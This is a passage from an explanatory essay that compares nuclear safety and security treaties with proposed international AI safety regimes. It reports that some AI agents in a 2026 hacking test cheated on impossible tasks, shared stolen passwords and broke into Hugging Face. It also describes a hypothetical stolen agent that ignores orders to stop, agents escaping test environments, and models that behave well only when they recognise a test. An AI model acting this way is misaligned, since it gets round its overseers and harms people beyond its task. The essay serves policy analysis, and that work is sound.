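The ceiling would not stop the use of models that companies have already trained. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, some copies of which joined the attack on Hugging Face, could remain in use after the treaty took effect. Inspectors would make sure that nobody retrained it on a large scale, but this would also limit how much OpenAI could correct its behaviour. The company would have to use smaller training runs, monitor the model, restrict what it may do, or seek an exception for safety work.

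A ceiling adopted in 2025 would probably have prevented the summer's incidents, since the models involved almost certainly exceeded it. But it would also have forbidden nearly every new frontier model, including the great majority that have not been involved in any break-in. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would restrict development much less, but it would have prevented the incidents only if an institute had discovered the agents' behaviour in tests, which OpenAI's own staff failed to do.

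### Would the United States and China agree?

Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept their plan, and that the United States would lose its lead under it. They estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. Since then, Trump has ruled out "putting on brakes", and the accord he signed with six companies in September is voluntary.

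MIRI replies that states often lack the will to adopt a policy until a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly creates it. It also proposes reaching the treaty in stages. First, the United States and China would promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and warn each other of large training runs, before negotiating limits on training.

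The first of these steps is a misuse ban, and the second resembles the incident channel that the two governments announced in September. Supporters of a single regime may therefore have to begin with the kind of separate, weaker measures they consider inadequate. The later stages might also never follow, because governments could adopt the channel and feel that they had dealt with the problem.

### Evidence that may come too late

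A government will want evidence of danger before it forbids something so profitable. MIRI would set limits before that evidence exists, because evidence of a superintelligence's intentions might arrive only once it was too powerful to stop. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would set limits only after the institutes found an unacceptable risk, so it depends on their tests revealing the danger in time.

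The proposals also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Luca Righetti, a researcher whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, wants tests convincing enough that a bad result would persuade policymakers to intervene, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would make developers prove that a model is safe, as other high-risk industries must. Their rule would protect the public better when tests are poor. However, they would ideally require developers to show how a model reaches its conclusions, and they accept that nobody can yet do this.

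Scholefield and colleagues expect that people may respond only to concrete harm, so they recommend requiring companies to report harmful AI incidents, partly to build support for a treaty. The incidents of 2026 suggest that such reports can change behaviour, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work. No government has yet responded by negotiating a limit on training.

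## Proposals for a separate AI safety convention

A government that refuses any limit on training might still accept rules for avoiding accidents. A safety treaty mostly requires things a state should want anyway, such as preventing its own companies' AI agents from escaping their test environments, while an arms control treaty requires it to give up an advantage over its rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the 1986 conventions on nuclear accidents, although they were bitter rivals and each had more than 20,000 nuclear warheads.

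Supporters of an AI safety convention hope to repeat that success. They will fail if rivals do not want one another to be safe, or if governments cannot report on safety without revealing the technology they are competing over.

### Standards, emergency agreements and certificates

Most proposals for an "IAEA for AI" are modeled on the Agency's safeguards. Cha (2024), in *Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety*, instead takes as a model the Agency's work on nuclear safety, where it writes technical standards that states can adopt. According to Hatz's (2025) review of 43 works, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Cha accepts that software that spreads and changes quickly is harder to monitor than nuclear material. Cha also notes that private companies dominate AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology in its early years.

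In September 2024, a group of scientists made a proposal closer to the accident conventions. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton met governance specialists, including Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing, for three days in Venice, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) series. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities.

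The statement's first proposal is a set of emergency preparedness agreements. Each state would have an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents within its borders. These authorities would meet in an international body and commit to registering models, disclosing information about them and reporting incidents. They would also agree on contingency plans and on tripwires, warning signs chosen in advance that trigger a response, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside server. Having already agreed on the response, the authorities could act without negotiating it during an incident.

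The second proposal, on prevention, would require developers to submit a safety case before using a model with capabilities above a set level. A safety case is a quantitative analysis that "would convince the scientific community that their system design is safe". Independent auditors would check it. The third proposal is a group of funds for research into AI safety and into ways of verifying developers' and states' claims about it.

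The Venice statement covers malicious use as well as loss of control, so its proposals are broader than an accident regime. In the longer term, it calls for an international regime to prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe. A state could join the emergency agreements without accepting that regime, but a suspicious government might see them as the beginning of a development ban.

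*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on how to make countries comply. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries rather than companies. Each country would license its own developers, and the IAIO would check that the country had adopted the agreed standards and could enforce them. The proposal excludes military AI, where Trager and colleagues expect slower progress.

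The proposals are modeled mainly on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines and airports and publishes the results. ICAO does not impose penalties itself, but if American officials find that a country falls short of ICAO standards, they can ban its airlines from operating in the United States.

In the AI version, a country could lose its certificate for letting a developer train a powerful model without checking the developer's precautions. Certified countries would then stop importing products that rely on AI from that country, and may also stop selling it advanced chips. The strongest form of the scheme would require each member to put these trade bans into its own law as a condition of certification. Punishment would then follow automatically unless governments acted to prevent it, whereas under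 most treaties governments have to act to impose it.

Such a scheme would provide a penalty that the Convention on Nuclear Safety lacks, but it would work best against small countries, because a ban on American or Chinese AI would badly hurt the countries that imposed it. Trager and colleagues admit that if one key state left, others might follow and the strong form of the agreement could collapse. It would also be harder to stop software at a border than to turn back an aircraft.

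### The nuclear duties applied to AI

An AI convention could follow the less coercive design of the Convention on Nuclear Safety. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, describes the duties under that convention as legislative, regulatory and administrative steps that each party takes within its national law.

| Nuclear duty | AI version | What already exists |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator with enough staff and power, separate from promoters of nuclear energy | A national authority that can inspect developers and halt a training run, separate from bodies that promote AI | The EU's AI Office supervises the most capable models, but also promotes AI |
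| Safety assessment before construction, before start-up and throughout a plant's life | A safety case before a large training run, before internal use, before release and after major changes | Companies' voluntary policies |
| A national report every three years | A yearly report on how the government supervises developers, with an annex on each frontier training run | Companies' own publications about their models |
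| Peer review of the national reports | Written questions and a meeting between national AI regulators | Occasional joint tests by allied governments |
| Tested emergency plans, and information for neighbouring states | Rehearsed plans to stop agents, cut their network access and warn foreign victims | Company response teams, and a US-China channel that still lacks a definition of an incident |

The safety assessment is the hardest of these duties to transfer to AI. A regulator can inspect a reactor before it starts up, when the fuel is not yet dangerously radioactive. An AI model can act on the world while it is still in training, so an assessment required only before release would come too late to address that risk.

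Trager and colleagues propose that a developer file its plans, including the training procedure, data and chips, with the national regulator before it creates a system. Nobody can test the model at that stage, so the first assessment could cover only the precautions, such as whether the practice networks are sealed off, who monitors the agents' reasoning and who may stop the run. Later assessments could examine the model's behaviour as its abilities grew.

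Regulatory independence is also a problem for AI. Law and Ho look for lessons in the IAEA's dual role of promoting and controlling nuclear technology. A government that wants its companies to lead in AI has a strong reason to give both tasks to one office, as Japan did with nuclear power before Fukushima. A convention could at least require each state to report each year who appoints the head of its regulator and who can overrule a decision to halt a training run.

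Peer review has a modest precedent between allies. Scholefield and colleagues cite a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model by the American and British AI safety institutes in 2024, before the model's release. Under a convention, governments would also examine each other's supervision, which is more awkward than testing a company's product. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, already reviews governments' supervision. It judges whether countries achieve 11 practical outcomes as well as whether they have the right laws, and it puts weak performers on a public "black" or "grey" list. The nuclear reviewers publish no such list of countries with poor safety.

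Companies have also promised outsiders more access. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days at OpenAI and saw records of past events. Evaluators already working there could have asked in June why the test was continuing after the first alert.

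An embedded evaluator would resemble the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, except that those inspectors work for the government. A company that invites evaluators can restrict what they see or end the arrangement. A convention could keep embedded evaluators but have the national regulator appoint them. Some of the works that Hatz reviews suggest having private auditors examine a company's security and management under public supervision, and having a public body run the model tests that matter most for safety.

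### A report on one training run

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose agent on 50,000 chips for 60 days, and its government has to report the run to other countries. Under the schemes proposed by Trager and colleagues or the Venice scientists, the developer would already have given the national regulator much of the material for that report. The government would find it harder to decide how much of it to send abroad.

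| Part of the report | What it would contain | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Number of chips, dates, total computation | How much computing power the company can devote to one model |
| Training method | Sources of data, what the training rewarded, whether agents worked together | Techniques worth copying |
| Containment | Which networks the agents could reach, who held the passwords, who could stop the run | Little about ability, though a hacker might find it useful |
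| Capability tests | Results on hacking, biology and other dangerous tasks | How good the model is |
| Misbehaviour | Unauthorised actions, attempts to deceive staff, alerts, and how staff responded | Some of what the model can do, and the company's mistakes |
| Safety case | Why the developer thinks the remaining risk is acceptable | A little or a lot, depending on the detail |
| Emergency plan | Contacts, shutdown procedure, date of the last exercise | Almost nothing |

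The scale and the test results are more revealing together than separately. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the run uses

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations

Suppose a foreign company needed 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model with the same test scores. Although the report doesn't describe any of its competitor's methods, the company can now tell from it that they are three times as efficient as its own. At the rate of improvement that MIRI's researchers cite, this is about a year's lead.

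Governments could hide most of this by reporting in broad ranges. Both training runs fall between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations, so a report giving only that range would not reveal the difference. The Venice statement proposes early-warning thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model might be close to crossing a forbidden line. A report could state whether the model had reached each threshold and leave the scores with the national regulator.

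Trager and colleagues propose a similar separation. National regulators would deal with the companies and see their secrets, while the international body would mainly judge the regulators. They consider this safer for countries with leading developers than an international inspectorate like the IAEA's. But foreign reviewers would have to trust a summary by the regulator whose competence they are judging, as those reviewing Japan did before Fukushima.

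Much of the information that would help prevent another accident is not the most secret. In a report on ExploitGym, the United States could have described the unsolved tasks, the shared software store and the decision to continue after the first alert. A foreign regulator could then check its own companies' tests for impossible tasks and shared storage without learning how OpenAI built the model. The report would still show how well the agents could break into servers, so sending it would carry some risk for the American government.

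The Venice scientists hope that research will eventually reduce the need for trust by producing methods that let a state check a developer's test results, or another state's declarations, without exposing private information. They call for research funding because these methods still need development. A convention negotiated now would have to rely mostly on summaries.

### When the United States helped its rivals

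Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, has studied when the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and when such cooperation failed. Hatz reports that Ding found two important factors, the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides. Sharing a complex technology requires engineers from both sides to work together closely as well as exchange information, and each side risks exposing secrets.

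The best-known example is the permissive action link, an electronic lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In the early 1960s, American officials spoke publicly about the idea, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would adopt it. The idea was easy to share because the principle is simple and Soviet engineers could build their own locks without seeing an American warhead. In the 1990s, however, the Clinton administration refused to share the technology with China because it feared China would learn too much about American weapons.

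These locks protect weapons against unauthorised use, so they belong to nuclear security rather than reactor safety. Cooperation on civil nuclear power was easier, because an American engineer could explain how to maintain a reactor's cooling pumps without revealing anything about a warhead. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that the two countries began working together on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety soon after their political opening in the early 1970s. China was eager to learn from the United States, which was far ahead.

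AI is harder to divide in this way. The same model may answer customers' questions, write software for an army and find flaws in a foreign power grid. China and the United States are also much closer competitors in AI than they were in nuclear technology in the 1970s. An American company that explained how it keeps its agents from stealing passwords would help Chinese companies sell more reliable agents, and perhaps help the Chinese armed forces use them.

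RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes from the same history that the United States may want to make its competitors safer for its own sake, as it did with the nuclear locks, but should take care not to advance Chinese AI in the process. It may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and focus on risk-management procedures and incident reporting. RAND also notes that contacts between experts can make later cooperation possible.

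On this evidence, rivals could probably exchange the parts of a safety report that cover containment, incidents and emergency plans, but they would be much less willing to share training methods or detailed safety cases. A convention might therefore spread good management practices more successfully than engineering knowledge. This is a serious limitation, because a country whose developers do not know how to align their agents needs the methods more than it needs a rival's emergency plan.

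#### Whether rivals want each other to be safe

A country benefits from its rival's safety mainly when the rival's accidents can reach it. American and Chinese AI agents can both break into computers abroad, so each government has a reason to want the other's companies to contain them. Trager and colleagues think the major powers also share an interest in avoiding a global catastrophe and in keeping small groups from using AI to threaten them. But they see a conflict that was weaker among the nuclear powers. All the recognised nuclear powers wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, whereas some governments might join an AI organisation mainly to learn what a rival's companies can do.

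Stafford and colleagues, whose work Hatz describes, modelled technology races and found that investment in safety could increase the total risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. If better monitoring halves the chance that an agent will cause an accident, but the company responds by deploying three times as many agents, the expected number of accidents rises by half. A government might therefore worry that helping a rival with safety would remove one of the few things slowing that rival down.

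Boudreaux and colleagues, also cited in Hatz's review, doubt that major powers will make a multilateral agreement on AI soon. They argue that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw that limiting the spread of weapons would benefit both. In their view, the major powers would first need a shared idea of what makes AI competition stable. This is a strong objection to a treaty restricting who may have advanced AI. The accident conventions of 1986 required less prior agreement, because no party had to give up a reactor and a large accident had just contaminated several countries.

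### Objections to the nuclear model

Some critics think the whole comparison between AI and nuclear technology is misleading. Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), accept that it offers some lessons but stress the differences. They note that UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an equivalent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

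Hatz's review helps to show which half the critics have in mind. It sorts the 43 works into four groups:

- the early history of nuclear technology, including the failed American plan of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear work under international control;
- international security and strategy, such as deterrence and arms races;
- international institutions and agreements, above all the IAEA and arms control treaties;
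- safety regulation within one country, with nuclear power and aviation as the main examples.

The literature uses reactor safety mainly as a model for national regulators. Work on international agreements mostly discusses inspection, arms control and limits on who may have the technology. Cha's work is an exception within the third group. Hatz's discussion does not mention the Convention on Nuclear Safety or the notification convention, which are both international agreements about accidents. Hatz finds the works on domestic safety quite optimistic, whereas most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress its limitations.

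Hatz argues that comparing two technologies can be useful even when they differ, partly because the comparison can show what to avoid. This applies to the nuclear safety treaties too. The designers of an AI convention could learn from Fukushima that confidential reviews did little to make a captive regulator independent, and decide to publish the reviewers' criticisms.

#### Detection and enforcement

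Ian Stewart and others object that AI is digital and hard to detect. This objection applies mainly to safeguards, because a safety convention starts from what governments and their regulators report about known developers. A state could leave a secret project out of its report, as it could hide a reactor, but the convention would still help with the projects it did report. The known incidents of 2026 all involved established organisations that any regulator could find.

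Wasil's doubts about enforcement also matter less for a peer-review convention. A safeguards agreement fails at its main task if nobody acts when a state is caught cheating. A peer-review convention has no penalties to enforce, so it can fail only at the more modest task of persuading governments to improve. People who want guaranteed compliance will see this as a reason to reject such a convention, or to add the trade bans that Trager and colleagues propose.

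#### General use and private companies

Several critics, including Klyman and Piliero, point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware. This makes it hard to decide which systems an AI safety convention should cover, harder than deciding how the Convention on Nuclear Safety applies to new reactor designs. A compute threshold could serve as a rough test. Misclassifying a system would do less harm than under a development ban, because a harmless model just above the threshold would have to be reported but would remain legal.

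The same critics mention the large role of private companies. The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires states to hold private licence holders such as TEPCO responsible, and an AI convention could apply the same rule to developers that keep control of their models.

Licensing would not work for a model whose weights the developer has published, because no licence holder can inspect or switch off all the copies. Nuclear law has no comparable problem, because a reactor cannot be copied and shared online. A convention could require a safety case before the weights are published, but it could do little afterwards.

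#### Speed and disagreement about danger

A more damaging objection is that AI develops too quickly for the nuclear convention's three-year review cycle. At the rate of improvement that MIRI's researchers cite, the computation needed for a given ability would fall 27-fold between meetings. Reviewers would often discuss models that companies had already replaced. Yearly reports and extra meetings after serious incidents would help, but small countries already struggle to submit their nuclear reports on time.

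Several authors in Hatz's review also contrast the present disagreement about AI's dangers with the reaction to Hiroshima, after which few people doubted what nuclear weapons could do. Governments that disagree about the danger are unlikely to accept the same limit on training, but they can more easily agree on procedures. Someone who considers fears of human extinction absurd may still want a foreign company to report that its AI agent has entered a hospital's computers.

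#### Assessing a model's safety

The most difficult objection to a safety convention is that the science is immature. The Venice scientists write that humanity has not yet developed the science needed to control advanced AI, and that testing gives only a coarse understanding of a model. Nobody can calculate what a new agent will do when it is given an impossible task and finds a stolen password, the way a reactor engineer can calculate how quickly the fuel will heat up if a pump fails.

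Gaps in the available tests affect safety rules more than a limit on training, since an inspector can count the computation used in training without understanding the model. A safety regulator has to judge whether the developer's case that a model is safe is convincing. If the tests miss a dangerous tendency, the developer may submit an honest case and the regulator may approve it in good faith. Foreign reviewers with the same tests would have no reliable way to notice the error.

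## Whether misuse and misalignment can be separated as diversion and accident are

A regulator who discovers that an AI system has caused harm must still decide which rules apply. In nuclear law this is usually easy, because missing plutonium is hard to mistake for a melted reactor core. Diversion and accident differ in four ways.

| | Diversion | Reactor accident |
|---|---|---|
| Physical trace | Missing material, or particles from undeclared enrichment | Damage at the plant and radioactivity outside it |
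| Suspect | The state | The operator |
| Other states' interests | Opposed to those of the state that is hiding something | Largely shared, because fallout crosses borders |
| International response | Censure, and possibly sanctions | Advice and emergency help |

AI has each of these differences only in part.

### Traces of an attack and of a failure

A state that wants a bomb has to obtain plutonium or enriched uranium before it can build one, and safeguards are designed to detect that step. Misusing an AI model may require no such step, because a user can switch from lawful to criminal work by typing a different instruction into the same model, running on the same chips.

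Misuse and misalignment can also cause harm that looks the same. Suppose somebody used a stolen password to copy a hospital's patient files. The hospital's logs would be identical whether a criminal had told an AI agent to do this or an agent had done it while looking for a quicker way to finish a lawful task. Richard Ngo made this point in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), a talk based on research he had done at OpenAI. He argued that as AI systems become agents, people will misuse them by telling them to act autonomously, and from then on the process will look much like misalignment.

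Records of the agent's instructions and reasoning can show whether an incident was misuse or misalignment, as they did at Hugging Face. But the party under suspicion usually holds those records and can delete or rewrite them, whereas particles of enriched uranium are harder to remove or alter. A treaty could require developers to preserve their records, though criminals would ignore it.

Nuclear investigators have a similar problem telling an accident from sabotage, because a radioactive cloud looks the same whether a valve failed or somebody opened it. Sabotage may be a closer parallel to AI misuse than diversion, because a saboteur causes harm directly, whereas a state that diverts plutonium is only preparing to cause harm.

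### Governments, companies and criminals

The second difference, in who is under suspicion, applies fairly well to misalignment. A company usually trains and runs the system, and its government can supervise it. The main exception is a government that runs its own models, perhaps in its armed forces, and so has to supervise itself.

Misuse is less clear-cut, because the suspect might be a government, a company or a teenager. Ngo thinks that most of the worst biological weapons, for example, have probably come from states, though people often imagine terrorists using a model whose weights anyone can download. Governments have a reason to restrict the publication of weights if the danger is terrorists, but a hostile army will have good models anyway, and publication might help the defenders.

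A misuse ban therefore needs different rules for governments and criminals. The rules for governments would resemble the NPT, with states checking one another. Most governments share an interest in stopping criminals, as they do when someone steals nuclear material.

### Helping a rival to be safe

A government may hide an accident, as the Soviet Union did after Chernobyl in 1986, just as it may hide a diversion. But it has no reason to want a neighbour's reactor to melt down, and little to lose by giving advice on reactor safety.

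Giving advice on alignment could be riskier. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI superior to humans at virtually every cognitive task. A would-be dictator could not use AGI to seize power unless it reliably did what he wanted. Making it obedient would reduce the danger that it takes over by itself, but increase the danger that its owner uses it to take over. The paper argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, and that today's systems may involve a milder version of the same tradeoff.

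A government that taught a hostile army to align its agents might then face agents that attacked exactly the targets they were given. This risk weakens the third difference, the shared interest in safety, more than anything in reactor engineering does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the conflict may be avoidable, because some alignment methods need not, in principle, increase misuse. They also recommend better governance and AI control, which limits the harm a system can do even if it is misaligned. Rivals could probably share control methods more safely than training methods, although control methods too might give a hostile army more confidence in an unreliable agent.

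### Punishment or help

The fourth difference is the response. Foreign experts advise a country after a reactor accident, but the country's own regulator may punish the operator, as the American regulator did at Peach Bottom. Under an AI accident regime, governments could likewise help each other and still impose penalties at home.

The hard cases involve people who did not want the harm but did not take enough care either. A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, lists five degrees of fault from law:

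- intent;
- oblique intent, where the person knows that the harm will be a side effect;
- recklessness, where the person knows that it might be;
- negligence, where the person should have known;
- accident, where nobody could have expected the person to know.

If misuse means intended harm and an accident means blameless harm, much corporate misconduct is neither. OpenAI's decision to continue its hacking tests after the first alerts might have been recklessness, negligence or an honest mistake, depending on what its staff understood at the time.

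### Arguments for dropping the distinction

The AI researcher David Krueger thinks most of the danger lies in this gap. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he argues that calling a catastrophe an "accident" excuses developers who should have known better, while calling it "misuse" suggests a villain who wants to destroy the world. Almost nobody wants that, but many people will accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. He compares the problem to climate change, which also results from people pursuing ordinary interests.

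Some people who replied to Krueger thought he had misread the word "accident". Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, added that the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame. An AI accident regime could also cover negligence if its drafters defined an accident as harm that nobody intended.

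Krueger's answer to Shah is harder to dismiss. He worries that talk of accidents makes people think developers just need to be more careful, when competition gives them reasons to be less careful. Reactor safety law deals with one incentive to be less careful by separating the regulator from the promoters of nuclear energy. It has no rule to slow a race between companies, because electricity companies do not go out of business if a competitor starts up its reactor six months earlier. An AI convention that copied only the nuclear duties would leave the competitive pressure on AI developers in place.

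*Misalignment and misuse* (2020), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, gives an example in which misuse and misalignment overlap completely. A businessman called Bob can buy an AI system that plans business strategy and will make his company thrive. He suspects that if everyone buys such systems, they will control everything within several hundred years, but he buys one anyway, much as businesses use petrol vehicles despite climate change. The systems eventually spend all the resources in the universe on keeping many 21st-century businesses thriving.

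Grace asks whether this case is misuse, misalignment or an accident. The outcome satisfies the AI systems' strange values, but it required people like Bob to choose it knowingly. The legislators who left the choice to Bob may have made a mistake. A misuse ban would hardly apply to him, because he uses a lawful product for a lawful purpose and the disaster is a side effect. A notification duty would not help either, because a government would not have an incident to report on any particular day. The case is better evidence of a gap in both kinds of rules than of the two kinds being the same.

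Ngo would replace the categories of misuse and misalignment with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AI systems that tries to grab power illegitimately. This is partly because a developer can use many of the same tools to monitor its models and its customers. Detecting a model that is waiting to change its behaviour also resembles detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has planted in a model. He thinks defenders usually do not need to know whether the humans or the AI systems are in charge.

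This works well for the first hours of an emergency. It is less useful for a treaty, because governments would disagree about which attempts to gain power are illegitimate. It also fits the incidents of 2026 poorly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test, and no human had joined them.

### What the distinction tells a regulator

The best defence of the distinction is practical. In a comment on Krueger's post, zeshen compared AI with guns. Better safety procedures can stop an actor from mistaking a real gun for a prop, but preventing a school shooting takes laws and security. Krueger conceded that the distinction may help in some very limited contexts but thought AI was nothing like guns.

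Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) make the same argument in more detail in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper. They group risks by the measures that reduce them. Misuse, in their sense, begins with a user who wants to cause harm, so developers test for dangerous abilities, restrict access to them and protect the model from theft. In misalignment, the system itself knowingly acts against the developer's wishes, so developers have to supervise its training better and limit what it can do if that supervision fails. Shah and colleagues put honest errors in a third group, mistakes. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. They expect ordinary testing to deal with most mistakes.

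The incidents of 2026 support this approach. Checking customers' identities would not have stopped agents that OpenAI was running itself. Better training may make an agent follow its instructions, but that offers little protection if a criminal gives the instructions. A regulator who recorded both events only as "AI harm" would not know which fix to require.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their risk categories overlap and leave some risks out. If a misaligned system recruited a criminal to help it steal its own weights, they would start with the measures for both misuse and misalignment. They leave open whether such combinations need measures of their own.

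### A stolen model

Suppose a gang steals the weights of an advanced model and retrains it as an agent to extort money from hospitals. The gang wants the agent to attack one hospital, but it goes much further.

| Stage | What happens | Rules that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | The gang copies the weights from a developer's servers | Security rules on guarding weights and prosecuting thieves |
| Retraining | The gang trains the model on examples of extortion until it stops refusing | Misuse ban and criminal law |
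| Attack | The agent locks a hospital's files, as ordered | Misuse ban and criminal law |
| Spread | The agent enters a foreign power company's network and ignores the gang's order to stop | Accident rules on warning and containment |

The last stage is plausible because retraining a model for one narrow purpose can change its behavior much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes this misalignment as broad but uneven, so a model may behave badly on some questions and normally on others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) more generally mentions scenarios in which misuse enables misalignment.

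Rob Bensinger, who also replied to Krueger, would count the final outcome as an accident. He argued that if someone tries to become a dictator but fails to align the AI, what that person wanted no longer matters, because the result will look much like any other accident. This is sensible advice for the power company, whose engineers need to contain the agent whatever the gang intended. It would be a poor rule for a court, since the gang intended the attack on the hospital and caused the rest.

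An accident regime based on reactor safety would also work poorly for the stolen model. As with published weights, no licence holder can switch off the copy, and the gang will not submit safety reports for peer review. The country where the gang operates has jurisdiction over it but may not know it exists. The original developer will know about the theft if its security is good enough to detect it, and could tell foreign companies how to recognise the model. A duty to warn would therefore be most useful if it began with the theft, before anyone knew whether the copy would be misused, misaligned or both.

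### Nuclear security and the Zaporizhzhia plant

Nuclear law has mixed cases too, and it handles many of them with a third body of rules, on nuclear security. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, opened for signature in 1980, requires states to protect nuclear material during international transport, make its theft a crime, and prosecute or extradite suspects. An amendment adopted in 2005 extended the convention to nuclear plants and to material used or stored domestically, and required states to make sabotage a crime. The suspect is normally a thief or saboteur whom every government wants to catch, so the convention does not need inspectors to check whether a state is lying.

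Sabotage fits two of the categories. The saboteur acts deliberately, as a state does when it diverts plutonium, but people living nearby need the same sirens and shelter as after an accident. Under nuclear law, security rules can apply to the saboteur and emergency rules to the radioactive release, so no one has to choose a single category.

The Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine is a harder test. Russia has controlled the plant since March 2022, and each side accuses the other of attacks around it, according to Anews' *IAEA seeks 9th local ceasefire at Ukraines Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2026). All six reactors are in cold shutdown, but their fuel still needs cooling, which takes electricity.

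On 25 November 2026 the Zaporizhzhia plant lost its only remaining outside power line, reportedly because of military activity. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that this was the 28th time since the war began that the plant had to rely on its diesel generators. The 12th was on 13 December 2025, nearly four years into the war, according to the IAEA's *Update 333*, so the other 16 came in less than a year. To save fuel during the November outage, staff turned off the heating and the reactors' cooling pumps, though they would have to restart the pumps from time to time as temperatures rose. The IAEA estimated that the diesel would last more than ten days.

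Whoever damaged the line may have wanted to cut off electricity but not cause a meltdown. "No one benefits from a nuclear disaster," said IAEA head Rafael Grossi. Deliberate attacks could thus cause a disaster that neither side intended.

None of the main nuclear treaties deals with this well. Safeguards inspectors could find all the fuel in its proper place. The Convention on Nuclear Safety gives Ukraine duties it cannot carry out while Russia holds the plant. The amended security convention excludes the activities of armed forces in an armed conflict, which are governed by the law of war instead. That law restricts attacks on nuclear power stations but is less clear about power lines many kilometres away.

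The IAEA has kept experts at the Zaporizhzhia plant since September 2022 and has negotiated eight local ceasefires so that engineers could repair electrical equipment. Repairs during one ceasefire ended an 18-day loss of outside power, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026). *Russia proposes local ceasefire from Dec 5 to repair power line* (2026) reports that by 1 December Russia's state nuclear company had proposed a ninth ceasefire, to start on 5 December, and said that Ukraine had not yet replied.

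The IAEA helped get power lines repaired without having to decide first who had damaged them. An international AI body could similarly help a power company shut out an AI agent while the agent's owner and the victim's government were still arguing about intent. But the IAEA could do this only because both armies let the engineers through, and the armies kept damaging the lines afterwards.

### A misaligned agent can behave like an attacker

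Reactor safety and nuclear security developed separately, with different treaties and professional communities. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue that AI policy should explicitly cover both. They define safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security as protecting the system from malicious people. Security failures often lead to safety failures, as in the case of the stolen model.

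They still want negotiators to keep "safety" and "security" distinct, since countries share safety techniques more readily than security techniques. Translation makes this harder because Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each use a single word for both. If the United States proposed an agreement on "AI safety" that included security, other countries might discover only later how much it covered.

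The two fields also assess risk differently. Safety engineers can often estimate how often something will fail by chance, while security engineers must assume that an opponent will look for the weakest point. Qi and colleagues note that even if chance would trigger a fault only once in a million times, an attacker may be able to exploit it every time.

Misalignment has features of both accident and diversion. Nobody intends it, so it is an accident in origin, but a misaligned agent may search for weaknesses as persistently as a human attacker. The agents in OpenAI's test shared what they found, so a flaw discovered by one became available to hundreds. An estimate based on random failures would have badly understated the danger. This is why Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and treat a possibly misaligned AI as an untrusted insider, like an employee who might be a spy.

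An AI accident regime would therefore have to rely more on security than reactor safety does. Peer reviewers could ask how often a company's agents make mistakes, but they would also need to ask whether its network could contain an agent that was trying to escape.

### Learning from accidents

Governments adopted the notification convention five months after Chernobyl and the Convention on Nuclear Safety eight years after it. The accident was terrible, but almost everyone in the world survived it and could learn from it. The plant's three other reactors returned to service, and the last ran until 2000. A reactor contains a limited amount of radioactive material, so physicists can estimate the largest possible release. Its faults may be hard to find, but they do not change when the reactor is being inspected.

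An advanced AI system might lack both of these advantages. If it permanently took power from humanity, people could no longer hold review meetings. It might also behave well whenever it recognised a test. Shah and colleagues, who work for a company building such systems, write that developers must decide how to prevent severe harms before those harms occur.

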